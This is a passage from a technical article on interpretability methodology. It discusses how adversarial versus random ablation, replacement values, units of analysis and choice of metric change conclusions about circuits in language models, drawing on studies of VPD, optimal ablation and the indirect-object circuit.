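Here r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while a piece with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. If g = 0.4, the mask is at least 0.4, and r = 0.5 gives a mask of 0.7. The Δ term always has an importance of 0, so it should be removable on every input.

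Ideally, the output stays nearly the same for every choice of r. Two pieces that cancel each other must then both count as important, because removing either one alone changes the output. A test that only removed everything outside the circuit at once could wrongly treat both as unimportant.

Nobody can test every choice of r, so VPD samples values in two ways. Stochastic sampling draws each r at random from 0 to 1, as did VPD's predecessor, stochastic parameter decomposition. Adversarial sampling uses gradient ascent to find values of r that maximize the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the masked model's. This divergence is zero when the predictions match and grows as the masked model gives less probability to tokens that are likely under the original.

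Training adjusts both the pieces and the importance network to keep the divergence low under both kinds of sampling. The training objective also keeps Δ small and pushes importances towards zero, so that each input uses few pieces. An extra penalty on pieces that are important on many inputs encourages the method to split a piece that does two unrelated jobs.

Bushnaq and colleagues explain why they require robustness with an extreme example, a decomposition with a separate piece for every training input. Each piece has an importance of 1 on its own input and 0 on all others, and reproduces the model's output on that input when used alone. This decomposition would pass a test that removes all the other pieces at once, but it is only a lookup table and explains nothing about the model. It fails when some of the supposedly unimportant pieces stay in place, because they interfere with the output.

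Requiring robustness to partial removal of the pieces outside a circuit also makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the model's answer to one prompt and another set explains its answer to a second, keeping both sets should reproduce both answers. Without this robustness, adding the second set could change the first answer.

### A decomposed language model under attack

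Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, 205 pieces had an importance above zero at each token position.

The table gives the model's cross-entropy (the average loss on the next token) under different masks. Only the original model includes the Δ term. The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss.

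| Pieces kept | Cross-entropy | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Each piece scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |

Random weakening raises the loss by 0.13 nats, which lowers the probability of the right token by about 12%. By this measure, removing the whole complement does more damage than weakening it at random, which is the reverse of the example with A and B. So an all-at-once test is not always the easier one.

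Adversarial masks do far more damage than random ones. Bushnaq and colleagues attacked the decomposition on a batch of 128 text sequences using increasing numbers of gradient steps.

| Attack steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, random masks on a random selection of the matrices gave a divergence of about 0.24. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 160 steps, the adversary had made the predictions much worse than uniform guessing, by changing only pieces that the method had marked as wholly or partly removable. The divergence was still rising at 320 steps, and the adversary may not have found the worst masks even then.

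Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is somewhat robust to about 20 steps and not at all robust to 160. They expect that better training could make it much more robust.

### Training with and without the adversary

Random masks are a poor substitute for adversarial ones during training because they are so similar to one another overall. At a typical token position, nearly 10,000 of the pieces in use have an importance of zero. If each gets a random mask from 0 to 1, their average strength is 0.5, with a standard deviation of only about 0.003. Random masks would almost never bring all of them close to zero at once, or remove a large coordinated group while keeping the others.

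Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition with the same settings but no adversary. The adversarially trained version had a much lower loss when r was small, so that the unimportant pieces were nearly gone. Without adversarial training, an attack could make the predictions worse than random. The attack table shows that this can still happen after adversarial training if the attack runs for long enough. Adversarial training therefore makes the decomposition harder to break but does not guarantee that it is faithful.

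### Six pieces or 150

The adversary greatly increases the size of the circuit researchers find for a single prediction. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". Bushnaq and colleagues kept the decomposition fixed and learned new importances for this prediction alone, penalizing the number of pieces. The resulting circuit had 150 pieces when they used both random and adversarial masks, and six when they used only the importances as masks.

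| Treatment of the other pieces | Probability of "her", six pieces | Probability of "her", 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Masks equal to the importances | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial masks | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six pieces pass even the random test, giving a higher probability than the full model does. Adversarial ablation reduces that probability to almost zero. Pruning with random masks alone gave a set of 14 pieces, which failed the adversarial test just as badly. Ablating random subsets of the complement is therefore not enough to expose the missing parts of this circuit.

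Some of the six pieces carry information from "princess" to the next position that the subject is female, and others respond to the verb. Removing one of the six from the intact model changed its top prediction to "his". The same six also predicted "her" when the prompt began with "The lady". The small circuit contains important routes, but it leaves out the parts that keep other routes from producing a different answer.

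The 150 pieces also give "her" a probability of 1.000 when everything else is removed, so a probability above the full model's 0.586 is not in itself a sign of a bad circuit here. The search rewarded a high probability for "her" and did not require the circuit to match the full model. It tests whether the pieces can preserve a prediction, which is slightly different from testing whether they reproduce the model's behaviour.

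The difference between six and 150 pieces is also partly due to the settings. The penalty on the number of pieces was 1.0 for the small circuit and 0.09 for the large one, so the first search had a much stronger incentive to drop pieces. The comparison is fairer for the closing bracket in "< u , v >", where the penalties were closer, at 0.1 and 0.05, and the circuits had 14 and 158 pieces. The adversary therefore probably accounts for much of the difference in size, but measuring how much would require equal penalties.

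The bracket example can also be checked against the intact model, which gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after "v". Removing the pieces that write the output of the second of its four attention layers at that position lowers this to 0.015. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed that layer's output pieces from the larger circuit and set its masks equal to the importances, the probability stayed near 1. With adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021. Setting the masks equal to the importances therefore hid a dependence that exists in the real model. The close match between 0.021 and 0.015 is weaker evidence than it looks, because adversarial masks are chosen to lower the probability whatever else is missing.

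Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects much of the literature on circuits, since most methods do not test against an adversary. The suspicion is reasonable, but their detailed examples come from a few short prompts in one small model and do not establish that other circuits have the problem.

### When the adversary exploits noise

An adversary can also break a circuit that most researchers would accept. In theory, a network can hold more circuits than it has neurons if the circuits overlap. The circuits not in use on a given input still interfere slightly, but this is harmless because their contributions mostly cancel.

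Suppose 10,000 inactive parts each add 0.01 or −0.01 to an output, with the sign chosen as if by coin flip. Their sum typically has a magnitude of about 1. If an experimenter keeps a random half, the magnitude is typically about 0.7. If an adversary keeps only the positive parts, about 5,000 of them, the sum is about 50. A circuit that produces a signal of 10 would easily survive the random removal, but the adversary's sum would swamp it.

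To withstand this attack, the circuit would have to include thousands of parts that do nothing useful on that input. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore don't require a circuit to be completely robust. They concede that the inactive parts are slightly involved in the output, but argue that leaving them out gives a much shorter description that is right in almost every case anyone would care about.

A always helps and B always hurts, so removing only A does damage on every prompt. The effects of noise, however, change sign from one prompt to the next, so a set of removals that does great damage on one prompt will do little on another.

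### One mask for a whole batch

When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same values of r for every text in a batch. In the example with 10,000 parts, an adversary attacking a single input can push the sum to 50. If it must choose one set of parts for 128 inputs with independent signs, its best option is to keep the parts that happen to be positive slightly more often than negative, which raises the sum by only about 3.5 on average. With 10,000 inputs, the increase falls to 0.4, less than the typical noise from a random half of the parts.

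Sharing the mask across prompts does not protect a circuit that omits A and B, because removing A lowers the logit difference by 4 on all 128 prompts. The restriction therefore weakens attacks that exploit noise but not attacks that exploit systematic cancellation.

Training uses a version that takes less compute. Each position in each slot of the batch has its own values of r, but these carry over from one batch to the next and change only three times per batch, in small steps. This gives the adversary little opportunity to fit the noise in any one text. Bushnaq and colleagues call this efficient but not principled, because training might leave the adversary stuck in a weak attack, so they evaluate the result with a fresh adversary.

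The circuits for single predictions lack this protection. Each concerns one prompt, so no other prompts stop the adversary from fitting that prompt's noise. The main limit on the attack is that it ran for only four steps. Some of the 150 pieces in the circuit for "her" may be there because they take part in the prediction, and others only because leaving them out would give the adversary more noise to exploit. Attacking the same circuit on many similar prompts with one shared mask would help to tell the two kinds apart.

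### How strong should the adversary be?

With shared masks, researchers still have to decide how much robustness to require. The result depends on the number of steps, their size and the number of texts in the batch. Judging by the attack table, a researcher could call the same decomposition fairly robust after 20 steps or completely broken after 160. Taking more steps produces more damaging masks, but some of the extra damage may come from noise that happens not to cancel within the batch.

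How strict the test is also depends on how the method divides the network. An adversary that can weaken two pieces of one mechanism separately has more options than one that must weaken them together. Bushnaq and colleagues note that VPD's adversary may be stricter than necessary because VPD groups its pieces only after training.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a practical standard based on which removals someone would actually want to make. For example, an engineer might try to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the pieces that matter only in texts about biology. The edited model should still behave normally on other texts. A failure on one unrelated sentence would matter little, but failures on many would mean the decomposition had wrongly marked those pieces as unimportant in those sentences. The required strength therefore depends on the intended use, and they admit they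 have no fully satisfying general answer.

Comparing circuits depends less on this choice than applying a single pass mark does. An experimenter can run the same attack on two proposed circuits, and on random sets of components of the same size, and plot the damage against the number of steps. If one circuit suffers less damage at every number of steps, the cutoff does not affect the ranking. Circuits of different sizes are harder to compare, because a larger circuit leaves the adversary fewer components to change.

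## How the replacement value, the unit and the metric change the curves

An experimenter chooses what replaces a removed component, what counts as one component and how to measure the damage. Like the number of attack steps, each of these choices can change the result while the network stays the same. Each can move the random curve, the adversarial curve or both, and so create or hide a gap between them.

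### Lost information and misleading information

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways an ablation does harm. Deletion removes information about the input that later components need. Spoofing inserts wrong information, which can make the model treat its input as a different one or give later components a mix of signals that never occurred in training.

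Suppose a head signals that "John" is the repeated name. Replacing its output with its output on a sentence that repeats "Mary" deletes the signal and also inserts a false one. Its mean output over many sentences favours no particular name, but may be a value the head never produces. Zero favours no name either, but it also removes the head's constant offset. Training with dropout adapts a network to zeros, so zero ablation comes closer to pure deletion in such networks.

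Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

M(X) is the model's normal prediction on input X, M(X, a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, L measures how far apart the two are, and E is the average over inputs. Gradient descent, starting from the mean, finds a*. Because a* is the same for every input, it carries no information about any one of them. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, each of which does at least as much damage as a*. Any damage such a replacement does beyond that of a* must therefore come from spoofing.

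One comparison of ablation methods covers single heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Its version of resampling replaces a component's output with the output from any other prompt in the task. It treats replacement from a near-copy of the prompt with different names as a separate method and uses that method as a reference.

| Replacement | Damage from the best constant, as a share of this method's damage (median) | Rank correlation with near-copy replacement |
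|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample from any prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage from zero ablation was spoofing. The last column matters more for targeted removal, because it shows how closely each method's importance scores match those of the reference. An experimenter who ranked components by zero ablation would remove them in a noticeably different order from one who used the reference.

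The choice of replacement value also affects how good a published circuit looks. Li and Janson measured the damage from ablating everything outside a circuit, and compared the hand-built indirect object circuit with circuits found by search. With the best constants as replacement values, the best circuit of the same size that they found had only 29% less damage. With the other methods, they found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less damage. They conclude that the other methods penalize good circuits for spoofing by the ablated parts. That is plausible, but a search can also exploit replacement values that happen to help, and fitted constants make this easier. For example, if most prompts in a test have the same right answer, the best constant may push the model towards that answer. Using prompts with balanced answers reduces this problem.

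### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for their circuit, using mean ablation of whole heads at particular token positions. In 2024, Miller and colleagues repeated the test and got lower scores when they resampled instead of using means, and when they ablated at every token position. The score rose as they averaged over more reference sentences, presumably because a mean over a few sentences still contains traces of the names in them. The score also depended on the order of the two names in the sentence.

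The order of averaging and dividing also changed the scores. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 3/2.5, or 120%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by dividing first. Dividing first also produced outliers of tens of thousands of percent, as we would expect when the model's logit difference is close to zero. A median with the spread across prompts is easier to interpret than either average.

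Some of these differences arise because the methods measure different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. At each position, the transformer outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries each token's position to an attention head, and this information is the same for every input. The edge therefore looks unnecessary under resampling, which leaves the information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. An earlier study had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but searched for it by resampling, and its three search methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both and made all three methods work on edges, each one recovered the circuit perfectly.

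### Why the adversarial curve can move more than the random one

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, plotted random ablation curves for several models using different replacement values. They removed attention neurons, the numbers that heads compute before the layer combines them, in steps of 10%. Besides the usual replacement values, they tried each neuron's most common activation, which they call its peak. The table gives the loss after randomly removing half the attention neurons.

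| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 2.24 | 1.89 |
| Peak | 2.93 | 2.35 |
| Mean | 3.09 | 2.43 |
| Zero | 3.19 | 2.49 |
| Resampled from random characters | 4.53 | 4.52 |
| Resampled from random tokens | 4.89 | 4.71 |
| Resampled from generated text | 4.26 | 5.88 |

With half of its attention neurons ablated, Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to 50% under mean ablation, but to between 18% and 27% under resampling. Halving its accuracy therefore requires removing more than half of the attention neurons under mean ablation and fewer than half under resampling. These forms of resampling are unusually harsh because they use random characters, which have much less in common with the original text than a near-copy does.

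Zero and mean ablation gave similar curves, probably because most attention neurons have activations centred on zero. Pochinkov and colleagues also found a minority centred elsewhere. Setting those neurons to zero may give them an abnormal value that harms performance even if they carry little information.

Replacing neurons' outputs with their means instead of zeros can change the adversarial curve much more than the random curve. Suppose 20 of a layer's 1,000 neurons have a large constant output. A random set of 20 contains 0.4 of them on average, so switching from zeros to means barely changes the random curve. An adversarial search that uses zeros may choose all 20. Switching to means could then remove most of the damage on the adversarial curve and most of the gap between the two curves.

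The choice of replacement value can change whether a head appears important. An independent experiment in 2026 studied a learned feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that responds when a word or phrase appears for the second time. Zeroing head 3 of that layer cut the feature's activation by 57%, while zeroing head 6 cut it by 12%. Replacing head 3's output with its mean raised the activation by 7%, and replacing any other head's output with its mean did not lower it much.

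Zero ablation may still have given the right answer. The feature detects repeated tokens, and every test prompt contained one, so the mean may have preserved part of that signal. Taking the mean over text both with and without repetitions would help settle this. The experiment also covered only one layer of one model.

Li and Subramani got nearly the same results for heads and MLP blocks whether they replaced activations with zeros or with means, but they removed whole circuits. Removing a large circuit may do similar damage under both methods even if the methods give different results for individual heads inside it. An adversarial curve at small k depends on individual heads, so it may still change with the replacement value.

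### A bottleneck that no single neuron reveals

Concentration depends on how we divide up the network. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons carries one number, s. Every neuron has an activation of s/10, and the next layer recovers s by adding the activations and dividing by 10. If we zero any k neurons, the next layer computes s × (1 − k/100) instead. The random and adversarial curves are therefore the same straight line, and the effective count of contributors is 100, so the signal is fully distributed by this test.

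The 100 activations are also the coordinates of a point in a 100-dimensional space. As s changes, the point moves along a single direction, in which all the neurons rise and fall together. We can describe the same point with 100 new perpendicular axes, one of which lies along that direction. Removing this axis means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it, which deletes s entirely. Removing any of the other 99 has no effect. The adversarial curve now falls to zero at k = 1 and the effective count is 1, although the average random curve is the same straight line as before. If the axes pointed in random directions instead, the effective count would be about 34.

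Both descriptions of the layer are correct. There is some reason to prefer neurons as the units in an MLP block, because the block applies its nonlinear step to each neuron separately. There is less reason to treat individual channels of the residual stream as units.

An adversary who can remove any direction may also find an uninformative bottleneck. The final logit difference between "Mary" and "John" depends on one known direction in the last residual stream, so removing that direction brings the difference to about zero in any transformer, whether one head or a hundred wrote the answer there. A directional bottleneck is more informative if it lies earlier in the model and if removing the same direction also breaks the behaviour for other names.

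### Several heads, one query piece

In attention layer 1 of the language model whose weights Bushnaq and colleagues split into pieces, one head places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, on average. Several other heads in that layer also attend to the previous token, so removing heads one at a time would make the behaviour look distributed.

An attention head sets how much it attends to each token by comparing a query from the current token with keys from this token and earlier ones. Bushnaq and colleagues found one query piece and one key piece that interact strongly at short distances in several heads. When they ablated the query piece, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating any other query piece in the layer made no visible difference. Only 15 pieces of the query matrix are in use, so testing them one at a time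 is a quick way to find the one these heads depend on.

Only the choice of which tokens to attend to is concentrated in this way. The heads seem to read largely different information from those tokens, and the matrix that reads it has 226 pieces in use. An adversary who removes one head would eliminate only that head's contribution, but removing the query piece could disrupt the transfer through several heads at once.

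Bushnaq and colleagues measured the drop in attention, not in the model's performance, so the query piece is a bottleneck for an attention pattern but not necessarily for next-token prediction. The query piece is also active on nearly every token and helps the heads attend to punctuation, so any loss in performance after its removal might have little to do with the previous token.

### Heads and edges

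Removing a head (a node in the network's graph) cuts all of its outgoing edges at once, so the same k means different things on a curve for heads and a curve for edges.

An adversary who can remove individual edges may also find damage that one who can remove only whole heads would miss. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference through one later component and subtracts 2 through another. Removing the head leaves the logit difference unchanged, but removing only the edge to the first component lowers it by 2.

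Testing the indirect object circuit on heads gives a different result from testing it on edges. Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of edges, but tested it by ablating the heads outside it. This left intact many connections between the circuit's heads that were not in their description. When Miller and colleagues ablated those connections as well, the median score rose to well over 100%, which means the isolated circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. On balance, the extra connections must have been reducing the preference for the right name. In the copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues, extra connections helped instead, so we cannot assume that a test on heads is easier or harder than a test on edges. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit in the units that define it, including the token positions if the circuit specifies them.

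### When loss and accuracy disagree

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) zeroed nine heads in the first four layers of Pythia 1B and measured the damage in three ways on 2,000 passages of ordinary text. The table also shows the result of removing ten heads from a similar model, OLMo 1B.

| Metric | Pythia 1B, before and after | OLMo 1B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
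| Loss | 5.96, 6.01 | 6.03, 7.47 |
| Accuracy | 27.9%, 21.1% | 27.8%, 10.4% |
| Score (logit) of the right token | 12.19, 9.19 | 11.44, 6.56 |

In Pythia 1B, loss rose by only 0.05 nats, although the right token's score fell by 3 points and accuracy fell by nearly a quarter. Xu takes this as a sign of redundancy, with later layers rebuilding much of what the nine heads had contributed. The numbers have a simpler explanation. For each prediction,

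loss = log Σ exp(score of each token) − score of the right token.

If the right token's score falls by 3.00 on average and the loss rises by only 0.05, the log-sum-exp of all the token scores must have fallen by 2.95. So the competing tokens' scores, taken together, fell almost as far as the right token's. Lowering every score by the same amount changes no probabilities, and most of the 3-point fall looks like a shift of this kind. The same calculation for OLMo 1B gives a shared fall of about 3.4 out of 4.9 points. Shared shifts don't affect logit differences or log probabilities, because they cancel.

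The lost accuracy in Pythia 1B is real damage, however, and an average loss can hide it. Suppose an ablation lowers the right token's probability from 0.5 to 0.2 on one prompt, so that another token overtakes it, and raises it from 0.001 to 0.0025 on a second prompt. The two changes in loss cancel, but the model now gets the first prompt wrong and still gets the second wrong. Something similar may have happened in Pythia 1B, where zeroing random heads lowered the average loss by 0.24 nats.

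The same ablation can look helpful on one metric and harmful on another. In OLMoE, Xu zeroed 22 heads and found that loss improved by 0.65 nats on one group of 637 passages, but the correct token's score fell by 1.5 points. A search that maximized loss would avoid these heads, but one that minimized the correct token's score might choose them.

Xu recommends reporting all three metrics and treating the right token's score as the main one. Reporting all three is sensible, but the shared shifts make that score a poor main metric. Xu also expresses each effect in standard deviations of five random removals, which can mislead. In OLMo 1B, a removal that raised the loss by 1.85 nats scored 1.8 standard deviations, while one that raised it by 1.44 nats scored 36, because the random sets in the second test varied much less.

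### Damage below the threshold

Accuracy can hide early damage because it depends on a threshold. Suppose a model chooses between two names with a logit difference of 3.6, and several heads each contribute 0.5 to it.

| Heads removed | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 97% | 0.03 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 83% | 0.18 | 100% |
| 7 | 0.1 | 52% | 0.64 | 100% |
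| 8 | −0.4 | 40% | 0.91 | 0% |

The logit difference falls in a straight line, the loss rises slowly and then faster, and accuracy stays perfect until it collapses. An experimenter who saw only the accuracy curve might conclude that backups protected the behaviour through the first seven removals. Over many prompts with different starting margins, accuracy would fall more gradually, but the early damage would still be hard to see.

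Accuracy can also hide a gap between the random and adversarial curves. Suppose one head contributes 1.8 to the logit difference and nine others contribute 0.2 each. After one removal, the logit difference averages 3.24 if the head is chosen at random and is 1.8 if the adversary chooses it. The logit difference stays positive in both cases, so accuracy is 100% either way. The gap would also show up in accuracy if the prompts had smaller margins to begin with.

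### Information that the model does not use

Some researchers measure what survives an ablation with a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from the network's activations. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. After an ablation, the probe may still recover the right answer when the network's later layers cannot, so a removal curve based on the probe would stay flat while the network's behaviour collapsed. The curve can also fall while the behaviour stays the same, if the ablation destroys information that the probe relies on but the network does not use.

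Li and Janson compared two ways of reading a model's prediction from its middle layers. The first, the tuned lens, trains a linear map from the activations to the final output. The second replaces what later attention layers add at the last token with fitted constants, then runs the model's own MLP blocks to complete the computation. To test which method used the activations as the model does, they altered the activations and checked whether each method's prediction changed similarly to the model's output. In GPT-2 XL, the second method matched the model better at every layer.

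Even this version could produce answers that the model did not give. When GPT-2 XL sorted Wikipedia entries by topic after seeing examples with wrong labels, answers read from the best layer were 28.8 percentage points more accurate than the model's final answers. One explanation is that later layers copied the pattern of wrong labels. If so, ablating the components that carried the right topic might make the answers from that layer much less accurate but barely change the final answers.

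Attention patterns can mislead in the same way. Early in Pythia 1B's training, Xu found heads that attended to the previous token 74 times as strongly as a baseline, yet zeroing them did not reduce accuracy. Early in OLMo 1B's training, zeroing another group of heads clearly lowered accuracy, although those heads had not yet developed the attention pattern they later showed.

### Retesting a gap

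Testing whether the gap between chosen and random sets depends on the replacement value takes little extra compute. After the search, the experimenter ablates the same chosen set with zeros, means and resampled values, and does the same to matched random sets. If the chosen set lowers accuracy by 40 points more than random sets do under zero ablation but by only 5 points more under mean ablation, most of the gap under zero ablation came from the loss of constant outputs.

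Optimal ablation is a stricter version of this check. The experimenter jointly fits one constant for each component in the chosen set, then measures the damage on fresh prompts with balanced answers. If the behaviour still fails, other constants are unlikely to restore it, and the failure probably reflects lost information. Fitting constants for every candidate set during a search would be very slow, but fitting them for a few finished sets is practical.

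If the gap disappears in these tests, the original set may have been especially damaging only under one replacement value. Another set might still do great damage under the new value, so the experimenter has to repeat the search before concluding that the network is robust. A new metric also requires a new search, because minimizing accuracy may select different heads than minimizing the logit difference. Recording the logit difference, the log probability and accuracy in every run takes almost no extra computation.

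Changing the unit always requires a new search. To compare heads with edges, the experimenter can plot each curve against the share of units removed and also report the number of removals an adversary needs. Directions need a different control, because a random direction in a large layer usually carries very little of what the layer computes. It is fairer to compare the chosen direction with others along which the activations vary about as much. If removing the chosen direction does far more damage than removing those, on prompts not used to choose it, the bottleneck is unlikely to be just a product of the search.
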